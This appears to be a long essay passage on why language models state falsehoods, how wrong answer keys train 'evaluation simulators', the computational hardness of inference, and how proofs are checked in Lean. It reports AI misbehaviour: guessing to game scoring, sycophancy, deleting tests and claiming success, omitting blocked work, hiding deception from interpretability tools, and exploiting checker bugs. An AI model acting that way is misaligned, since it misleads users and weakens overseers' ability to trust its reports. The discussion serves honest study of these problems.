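Other companies' models also confidently state falsehoods, an error called *hallucination*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces it to what each stage of training rewards.

The first stage of training rewards a model for matching the patterns in a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this leads to errors even if every sentence in the text is true. They imagine a test that mixes equal numbers of true statements and random false ones. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold. If a model fits its training text well, its error rate when generating text is at least about twice its error rate on this test.

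Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no way to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It can then only guess on the test, so it gets about half the statements wrong, and nearly all the dates it generates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

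A model could avoid all these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to. But most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has confidence c in its best answer, its expected score is c for giving that answer and 0 for abstaining, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Even a randomly chosen day of the year has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

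Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting a tenth of them right. The model that guesses ranks higher, with a score of 64 to 60, although it gave 36 wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

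c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
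| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

With a penalty of 3, the guesser's score falls from 64 to −44, while the abstainer still gets 60.

This sets the relative weight of truth and error, which James's two laws left open. A true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses t/(1 − t). Stating the penalty in the question matters because a model that has to guess it can't know how cautious to be. Some school exams have long worked this way, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT.

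The rule reveals less about a model's confidence than a Brier score does, since a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure will both answer when t is 0.75. Testers can recover some of that detail by asking at several thresholds and checking whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, "I don't know" could earn partial credit, but possibly less than a fair answer containing invented facts. They conclude that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

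The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain how much of the problem it explains, because companies don't have to train their models on the scores that public rankings use. Companies that want to top those rankings still have a reason to produce models that guess.

### When the marker is wrong

A penalty for errors helps only if whoever marks the answers can recognise an error. In October 2026, Musk told a gathering of Tesla owners in Texas that he had looked through records of Grok's training and found right answers marked wrong. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his remarks in *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026). Some questions were ambiguous, some had no settled answer, and for some the answer key was wrong. When the marking program rejected a correct answer, Grok began looking for any answer that would pass.

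Musk said Grok's written reasoning read like that of someone answering with a gun to their head, and he worried that a mistreated superintelligence might take revenge. A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of distress because training shapes it too. But the incentive he described is real, and it may matter more for honesty than the pressure does.

The effect of errors in an answer key depends on whether they follow a pattern. Suppose a key is wrong on 50 questions out of 1,000. If the mistakes are random, a model can't predict them, so its best policy is to give the true answer every time and score 950. But if all 50 come from the same faulty unit conversion, a model that learns to make the same error will score 1,000. Rewarding it for matching the key then teaches it to say things it has reason to think are false.

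Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They study *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI to report its beliefs honestly even on questions whose answers its developers can't observe. They call an agent that says what the marker believes an *evaluation simulator*. If the marker makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be an evaluation simulator, because no other policy earns as much reward.

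Grading every answer correctly during training does not fully solve the problem. Suppose engineers train an AI to judge whether code works, using only programs simple enough for them to label correctly. An AI that reports its own view and an AI that predicts what the engineers would say will give the same answers throughout training and earn the same rewards. They will disagree only later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find. The honest AI will report the flaw, while the AI that predicts the engineers' answers will say the code is fine.

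| Marker during training | Marker in other circumstances | What rewarding approved answers produces |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Always right | An honest agent, if it is capable enough and its observations settle the answer |
| Always right | Sometimes wrong | Possibly an honest agent, possibly an evaluation simulator |
| Wrong in a way the agent can learn | Any | An evaluation simulator, if the agent is robustly capable |

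The result for the code example shows only that training may produce a simulator, not how likely this is. It also applies only to training methods that don't favour one robustly capable agent over another. If training favoured the honest agent, perhaps because reporting a belief takes less computation than modelling an engineer, the theorem would not apply. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced AI.

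An evaluation simulator can have very accurate beliefs, because knowing where a flaw is helps it predict when the engineers will miss it. Training an AI to predict evaluations can therefore make its beliefs more accurate while making its reports less honest.

One response is to get better at checking the AI's answers. Most astronomers could only infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Better instruments and experiments likewise let developers check answers they once had to guess at, though never all of them. Musk has something similar in mind when he says that "Reality is the best verifier". For example, a test can show whether a rocket engine works, whatever an AI claims about it.

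That would reward accurate beliefs about engines, but Patel says people also want an AI to tell them the truth about what it has done. An AI that understands physics perfectly could still mislead its developers about the engine it designed. Patel notes that models can already cheat in simpler ways, such as deleting the test a program is supposed to pass and then reporting success. Musk grants that physical success isn't all we want from an AI.

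The other response is to look inside the network, so that training no longer depends only on the AI's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to give feedback. Musk wants tools that trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to its origin in the model, and he praised Anthropic's work on them. But if developers reward a model for looking honest under inspection, it may learn to hide its deception from the tools. Mowshowitz calls this kind of training "The Most Forbidden Technique" and suspects that Musk intends to use it. Developers could avoid the risk by using the tools only to check a finished model, but then the tools would not help train it to be honest.

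Marchal and colleagues place less weight on an AI's ultimate goals. They propose that people should trust an AI as a source of knowledge only if it shows competence, makes claims that others can test, and behaves as a good inquirer typically does. They also propose technical systems that record where its information came from. These standards are easier to check than whether an AI loves truth, but an evaluation simulator could meet many of them wherever its evaluators' judgement is sound.

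### How truthful recent models are

Language models hold information about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research in which both a model's answers and its internal activity helped predict whether it was right. But models don't always use this information when they answer. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, despite an instruction to answer only if it knew.

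Greater capability removes some errors of this sort but not others. DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, reliably found the single D. But reasoning can't recover a birthday that a model never learned. A model with internet access can look it up, but if the search fails, grading answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing.

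*Sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, is harder to fix with a better answer key because it often concerns questions that have no answer key. Musk described this failing when he complained that Grok was too eager to please. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and that xAI eventually had to instruct it not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. A model that looks up its owner's opinions before answering is close to an evaluation simulator, whether or not anyone meant to train it to be one.

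A model can also mislead people by leaving things out. For example, a coding agent that can't complete part of a task because a file is missing might hand over the rest without mentioning the problem.

An agent can fail to mention a missing file without writing a false sentence. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for answers to questions, so the agent can break their rule only if someone asks about the file. Marking only the finished work as right or wrong wouldn't catch the omission either. Developers could instead tell the agent to list anything that blocked its work. If it then reported the missing file, the earlier omission was probably more a failure to report the problem than a failure to detect it.

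## Why exact answers are expensive to compute

Good's theorem assumes that deduction takes no computation, so an agent that has the evidence also knows everything the evidence implies. Mathematics shows that this is unrealistic. The axioms mathematicians have used since the 1920s imply the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the spacing of prime numbers, but nobody derived it from them until November 2026. Similarly, a wind turbine's sensor log may contain enough evidence to identify the turbine's faults, but working them out could take more computation than anyone has available.

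### How the number of possibilities grows

Suppose a turbine has n parts, each of which either works or doesn't. An agent could prepare for any question about them by storing a table with the probability of every combination. Each part doubles the number of combinations, so the table needs 2ⁿ entries.

If the parts fail independently, the agent needs only one number for each of the n parts, because it can multiply them to get the probability of any combination. This assumption is usually too simple, since one lightning strike may damage several parts. A *Bayesian network* is a compromise in which each variable depends directly on only a few others. A part that depends on three others needs eight numbers, one for each combination of their states.

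| Parts | Full table | Each depends on three others | All independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 80 | 10 |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 240 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 800 | 100 |

A model of a hundred parts therefore fits in a tiny file, but using it can still take a lot of computation. The obvious way to find the probability that the gearbox is broken, given a set of alarms, is to add up the probabilities of all the combinations of working and broken parts that fit the alarms, and there may be nearly 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

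### Why exact inference is hard

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example of a hard problem in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity: finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group almost instantly by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible one.

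*NP* is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem is *NP-hard* if a method for solving it quickly would provide a way to solve every problem in NP quickly. "Quickly" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its cube.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. His proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For example, the puzzle might be to make both "a or b" and "c or not a" true. In the network, separate fair coin tosses determine whether a, b and c are true, and a final variable is true if their values solve the puzzle. Four of the eight possible combinations do, so the final variable has probability one-half of being true.

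If each of a puzzle's n yes-or-no variables is set by a fair coin flip, the probability of getting a solution is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ. An agent that could calculate this probability quickly for any such puzzle could also tell quickly whether the puzzle has a solution, by checking whether the probability is above zero. That problem is already NP-hard. The agent could also work out how many solutions there are, and counting them seems to be harder still.

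### Why approximation is not enough

Most agents could manage with a rough answer, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is NP-hard too. An agent that estimates every probability as one-half is never off by more than 0.5, but once it has to take evidence into account, even guaranteeing an error below 0.49 is NP-hard.

To see why, suppose an agent has a fast method with that guarantee. It can use the method to solve a logic puzzle:

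1. It enters as evidence that the final variable is true, which amounts to assuming that the coin tosses solved the puzzle.
2. It asks for the probability that a is true. If the estimate is at least 0.5, the real probability must be above zero, so some solution has a true. If the estimate is lower, the real probability must be below 1, so some solution has a false.
3. It fixes a accordingly, asks about b, and continues until every variable has a value.
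4. It checks the result. If the puzzle has a solution, the agent has found one.

An agent can use random sampling to estimate a probability, for example by simulating the turbine 10,000 times and counting how often the gearbox breaks. The estimate will usually be within 0.01 of the model's true probability, however many parts there are. The difficulty arises when the agent wants the probability given a certain pattern of alarms, because it has to discard every run that doesn't produce that pattern. If the pattern has a one in a billion chance, the agent needs about a billion runs for each one it keeps. Other sampling methods do much better on many networks, but Dagum and Luby's result means that none is likely to do well on all of them.

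Cognitive scientists who model the mind as Bayesian have often replied to such results that the brain only approximates Bayesian inference. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't make these models feasible. One of their examples is finding the most probable explanation, such as the most likely combination of faults behind a set of alarms. Finding an explanation whose probability is close to the highest is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low.

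They accept that approximate methods often run fast and perform well. But they argue that these methods succeed only on networks where the problem is manageable, so a modeller should say what makes those networks manageable.

### Restrictions that do help

One such restriction is low *treewidth*, which means roughly that the network's connections are close to those of a branching tree. The simplest case is a chain. Suppose the chance of wind is 0.8 after a windy day and 0.3 after a calm one. If the chance of wind today is 0.7, tomorrow's chance is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the next day's is 0.625. An agent can compute the exact chance for the hundredth day in about a hundred such steps, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of weather. This works because once the agent has the probability for one day, it no longer needs the days before.

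Exact inference takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables times 2 to the power of the treewidth. A chain has a treewidth of 1. A square grid of weather stations, where each station's weather depends on its neighbours', has a treewidth equal to its side length. A 30 × 30 grid needs about a trillion steps, which is practical, but a 100 × 100 grid needs more than 10³⁰.

An agent that can describe its surroundings with few long-range connections can get exact answers with little computation. Whether such a description distorts the facts depends on the surroundings.

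### What P versus NP leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It implies that no method is fast on every network if P ≠ NP, where *P* is the class of problems computers can solve quickly. Nobody had proved that P ≠ NP as of 3 December 2026. Fortnow is confident that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, instead says that a proof is "not far".

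Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, was reacting to a run of AI proofs that included VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof concerns the permanent, a function of a grid of numbers that is as hard to compute as counting the solutions to a problem in NP. Exact inference requires this kind of counting, so the result suggests that exact inference is hard too. But the proof rules out only fast methods built entirely from addition and multiplication, and ordinary programs can use other operations.

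As Fortnow points out, even if P ≠ NP were proved, practical solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. If P = NP, the polynomial-time algorithms for NP problems might still be too slow to use. Usable ones would guarantee fast approximate inference, but not fast exact inference, which relies on exact counting that might remain hard.

The fate of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* in October 2026 illustrates the gap between theory and practice. It held that the time needed to solve logic puzzles like the one above, with up to three variables in each condition, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that it is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as roughly

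2^(n log log n / √log n),

which eventually grows more slowly than any exponential. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions, so in principle it speeds up exact inference.

These algorithms make no difference in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables or conditions. Majdoddin (2026) improves Anthropic's version in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, but even for an especially favourable type of puzzle, the improved version beats older methods only above about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

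The refutation removed the basis for some theoretical results, such as Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag's 2010 proof, which assumed the hypothesis to show that fast inference requires low treewidth. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such results still hold in a slightly weaker form under an older conjecture from 1990, so the general picture has probably not changed much.

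### Unique Games and the best possible approximation

For some problems, researchers now know exactly how good a fast approximation can be, thanks to a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture as roughly the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation would do.

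In a unique game, each constraint links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. If a perfect solution exists, it is easy to find by choosing a value for one variable, following the links, and trying another value if they conflict. Games with only a nearly perfect solution are believed to be hard. According to the unique games conjecture, which is unproven, if the variables can take enough different values, finding a solution that satisfies 1% of the constraints is NP-hard even when some solution satisfies 99%.

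OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 along with a version that a computer can check. A standard technique for a wide range of optimisation problems, called *semidefinite programming*, replaces the problem with an easier geometric one and converts the answer back. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof implies that doing even slightly better than this technique is NP-hard.

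The best-known example is Max Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Semidefinite programming always achieves at least 87.9% of the maximum, and guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. OpenAI also proved this without relying on the conjecture.

A guarantee of 87.9% can mean little for an agent that reasons with probabilities. Suppose that, in the agent's model, each link whose ends differ doubles the probability of an explanation. Finding the most probable explanation is then the same problem as Max Cut. If the best explanation has 845 such links, the method guarantees only about 742, so the agent's explanation could be 2¹⁰³ times less probable than the best one.

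### The energy needed to erase a bit

Physics also sets a price on brute force. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The table shows the minimum energy for an agent that goes through every combination of n variables and erases one bit for each. The last column assumes a machine that handles 10¹⁸ combinations a second.

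| Variables | Minimum energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 millionths of a joule | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1 megawatt-hour | 40,000 years |
| 200 | the Sun's output for 380,000 years | 5 × 10³⁴ years |

Real chips use far more energy than this limit, so they could become much more efficient. Cooling the machine to 3 degrees above absolute zero would lower the limit a hundredfold, but that would allow fewer than seven extra variables, and refrigeration takes energy too.

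Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can avoid erasure by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. Such *reversible* computers could in principle use less energy than the limit, but they would still need time to go through all the combinations. A better solution is an algorithm that doesn't go through them all, like the one for the chain of windy days. So the limit shows that brute force is hopeless for large problems, but it is much weaker evidence about how much computation inference needs in general.

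### Why no computer can be an ideal predictor

More time and energy can't overcome every obstacle. Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, on which AIXI is based, gives a weight of 2⁻ˡ to every program of l bits that could have generated the data so far. It then predicts whatever the programs with the most total weight predict. No computer can calculate its probabilities exactly. Leike and Hutter give a short proof:

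1. Suppose a program could calculate them. Use it to write a sequence of 0s and 1s, asking at each step for the probability that the next digit is 1. If the answer is above one-half, write 0. Otherwise, write 1.
2. The predictor gave each digit a probability of at most one-half, so it gives the first t digits together a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ.
3. But this recipe is itself a program. If it is 1,000 bits long, the predictor must give the sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, however long the sequence becomes.
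4. After 1,001 digits, these requirements contradict each other, so no such program exists.

For any predictor that a computer can run, the same recipe produces a simple rule that the predictor never learns. But an agent is unlikely to meet this problem by accident, because whatever produces the sequence must first do all the predictor's calculations.

As with the knowledge-seeking agents, a computer can approach the ideal but can't determine how close it is. It can keep running more programs and adding each one's weight when it reproduces the data, but no general method can distinguish programs that take a very long time to produce anything from those that never will. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes a version of AIXI that considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most t steps. A computer could run it, but the time needed is of order t × 2ˡ. Even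 with a limit of 1,000 bits, which is shorter than this paragraph, the computation would take far too long to carry out.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

An agent that can't work out every consequence of its beliefs needs a way to be uncertain about the consequences it hasn't worked out, and standard probability theory doesn't provide one. If A logically implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, so an agent certain of the axioms of arithmetic must be certain of every theorem. It can't assign a probability of 10% to the claim that the trillionth digit of π is a 7, because that claim either follows from the axioms or contradicts them.

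Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a solution in *Logical Induction* (2016), which treats an agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. A slow but reliable process keeps proving new statements. The agent is a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs on a fast program can make unlimited profits from the agent's prices while risking only a limited amount.

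Suppose the agent kept pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents, for ever later digits. About a tenth of these digits appear to be 7s, so a trader could sell a thousand shares for $300 and pay out only about $100. The trader could repeat this forever, which the definition forbids. If no fast program can find a better pattern in the digits, the prices must approach 10 cents. The agent then has sensible probabilities for digits it hasn't calculated.

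Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can run a logical inductor, and that it learns to assign high probabilities to some patterns of true statements before the slow process proves them. Their work shows that being uncertain about mathematics can be reasonable. But their algorithm is far too slow to use, because it has to set probabilities that no trader on an ever-growing list can exploit. The guarantees also concern the long run, so the probability it assigns to a particular statement on a particular day could be badly wrong.

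### What greater capability changes

Faster hardware helps little with brute force. A machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more yes-or-no variables in the same time, and one a million times faster only about twenty more.

Better ideas can help much more. A capable agent may notice that a problem is nearly a chain, find independence that a weaker agent overlooked, or invent a new algorithm. AI systems already do this. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, down from the previous record of about n^2.37. The following month it proved that no method can have a lower exponent.

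If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence will have no fast method that gives exact probabilities for every network. It may still do very well on the networks it encounters, and it can build machines and organise its work to avoid the hard ones. It has less control over problems that other agents design to be difficult. And however good a predictor it runs, there will be patterns the predictor never learns.

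## What it costs to check an answer

An agent without enough time or computing power to work out an answer may still have enough to check one. Someone factoring 8,051 could divide it by each prime number in turn, and would succeed on the 23rd, which is 83. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. For a number whose two factors have 50 digits each, trying each prime would take more than 10⁴⁶ divisions, yet a patient person could multiply the factors on paper in an afternoon. Better methods of factoring exist, but the published ones for ordinary computers also slow down much faster than multiplication as the numbers grow.

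Similarly, solving a Sudoku may require trying and abandoning many digits, but checking a completed grid only requires looking over nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The factors and the completed grid are both *certificates*, short pieces of evidence that anyone can check quickly. Even an NP-hard puzzle can have a solution that is easy to check.

Whether a certificate exists depends on the exact claim. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but not that it has only one. Nobody knows a short certificate of uniqueness that works for Sudokus of every size.

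### How large the gap is

*Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (Rivin, 2026) compares the time needed to find an answer with the time needed to check it. Each problem lists several 3 × 3 grids of whole numbers and asks about the set of all grids that can be made by multiplying them together. A program builds the problem from a simple pattern, then scrambles it to hide the pattern. The program can use the pattern to check an answer in about a millisecond. On two of the problems, Gemini took about 30 seconds each and GPT took 840 and 960 seconds, and all four answers were right. Finding the answer took between 30,000 and almost a million times as long as checking it. On a third problem, GPT worked for 152 minutes, at a cost of about $5, and then responded that it could not determine the answer.

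These ratios overstate the usual advantage of checking. Rivin's checker is fast because it has access to the secret, and someone with only the grids and a proposed answer would have to do much more work. The timings also come from only a few runs.

Most checkers don't already know the right answer. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 language models check one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems without seeing the right answers. The models, which included GPT-4o, are much weaker than today's. They were better at recognising correct solutions on easy problems than on hard ones. They also missed more mistakes when a strong model had written the solution, presumably because a strong model's wrong solution looks more like a right one. If that still holds, a more capable AI will make fewer mistakes, but each will be harder to find.

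Checking could partly make up for a weaker solver. When GPT-4o filtered solutions from Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, the performance gap between the two models shrank by about three-quarters.

### Recalling and recognising a fact

A language model may fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but correctly answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" People also find it easier to pick a name from a list than to remember it. Neither question requires much computation, so this gap has a different cause from the one in factoring. The open question is harder because it has thousands of possible answers instead of two.

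Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall much more than recognition. Recognition scores average performance on true and false statements, so a model that always says yes gets only 50%. Two much larger models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, showed a similar pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recall nor recognise the most obscure facts, could recognise but not recall some better-known ones, and could do both for the best known.

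Davidson and colleagues then rewrote the training sentences to name a different cure. The models gave the new cure when asked for it, but when asked whether each cure was right, they answered yes to both the new one and the old one. So recognising a fact is a weaker check than multiplying two factors, because the model relies on what the same training taught it and gets no new evidence. Looking the fact up takes more work, but it can reveal that the training was wrong or out of date.

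### Claims with no short certificate

Suppose an AI designs a wind turbine blade and predicts that it will last 20 years. No quick calculation can confirm this, and the only complete check takes 20 years. Engineers can instead bend the blade millions of times in a laboratory, but that takes months and assumes that laboratory wear resembles wear in the wind.

Probabilities are also slow to check. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on n days, and that is the true chance, the share of those days with rain will typically differ from 70% by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). For 84 days, that is 5 percentage points, so twelve weeks of such forecasts are barely enough to distinguish a true chance of 70% from one of 60%.

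Scientists face the same difficulty. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) points out that a physicist reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only after choosing a theory and a good question to ask of it. An AI that excels at such calculations may still have no easy way to tell whether it is asking the right question.

### Checks that catch only some errors

Many quick checks test one feature of an answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, give the example of 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. The last digits alone show that the answer must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137.

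How many wrong answers a check catches depends on the kinds of mistakes the solver makes. Checking the last digit would catch 90% of wrong answers if they were equally likely to end in any digit. But it never catches the mistake of carrying the wrong number into the tens column, because that leaves the last digit right.

A model can also check an answer correctly without the result affecting the answer it gives. Kawada and Kellis gave twelve language models suggested answers to problems, some of them wrong. On one type of logic problem, the models adopted between 93% and 100% of the wrong suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them. By the reasoning behind Good's theorem, such a check has no value, because its result doesn't change what the model does.

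### When the answer key is wrong

When a checker disagrees with an answer, the checker can be wrong. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day to solve. They compared several AI agents' answers with the experts' answers. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the problems for an average of under $3 each.

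The agent's score looked lower at first because several more of its answers were marked wrong. But when Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the experts had corrected these, the agent's answer was right in each of these cases. Similarly, Rivin's answer key for one problem listed 6 until GPT gave the correct answer, 12.

As AI systems improve, a larger share of their disagreements with an answer key should come from errors in the key. Suppose an AI gets 2% of answers wrong and the key is wrong on 5% of questions, independently. The AI is then right and the key wrong on 4.9% of questions, while the AI is wrong on 2%. So the AI is right in about 70% of their disagreements, and a grader who trusts the key will mostly penalise it for correct answers.

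Chandra and colleagues rechecked only the problems where the AI disagreed with the answer key, so they couldn't find errors that the AI and the key shared. Most of their problems have long numerical answers, so two separate mistakes would rarely give the same number, but an expert and an AI could both rely on the same faulty published formula.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians can remove almost all of this doubt, but it takes a lot of work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking a proof this way takes far too many steps to do by hand, so people write it in a language such as Lean, and a program called a *kernel* checks every step.

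On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Most of the effort went into writing it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that this took months of work with Claude under expert guidance, and that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

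Running the checkers took hours. Among the results that Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted on the day of the release, one independent kernel had accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

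Running a checker still takes powerful hardware. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard's computer quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

People also have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3, but in Lean 0 is a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it closely, but other statements are harder to confirm. The classification of finite simple groups, a long theorem that the company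 Axiom has formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the Riemann proof that is about 76,000 lines long, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

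None of these checks shows why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with the help of several AIs. As of 22 November it had reached 265 pages, and its treatment of the central inequality still relied on thirteen unproved assumptions. Working out why the hypothesis is true is unnecessary for someone who only needs to know that it is, but it may be most of the effort for a mathematician who hopes to reuse the ideas.

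### Checking the checker

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the disproof exploited one bug in the kernel and a different one in a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker. The developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the report.

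In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on Machine Logic, the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson questions whether independent checkers are worth having. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed, and compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and breaks down when you need it. De Moura replies that the false proof depended on two separate bugs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs.

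De Moura's argument is convincing for accidental errors. If each of two checkers would accept one false proof in a thousand, and their failures are unrelated, both would accept only one in a million. That figure is less reassuring if a proof's author is looking for bugs, as a capable AI could, because a determined search may find one in each checker. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to, but he took the risk seriously enough to build a better checker.

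Breitner's checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under his close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, so the extra assurance takes little time.

Con-leche's proof still assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have a bug, so Breitner produced a second version in the programming language Rust, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. Each step makes an undetected error less likely, but some assumption always remains. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

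### When a check is worth its price

An agent can't keep checking forever, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and q the share of errors that the check catches. The check is worth buying if its price is less than

p × L × q.

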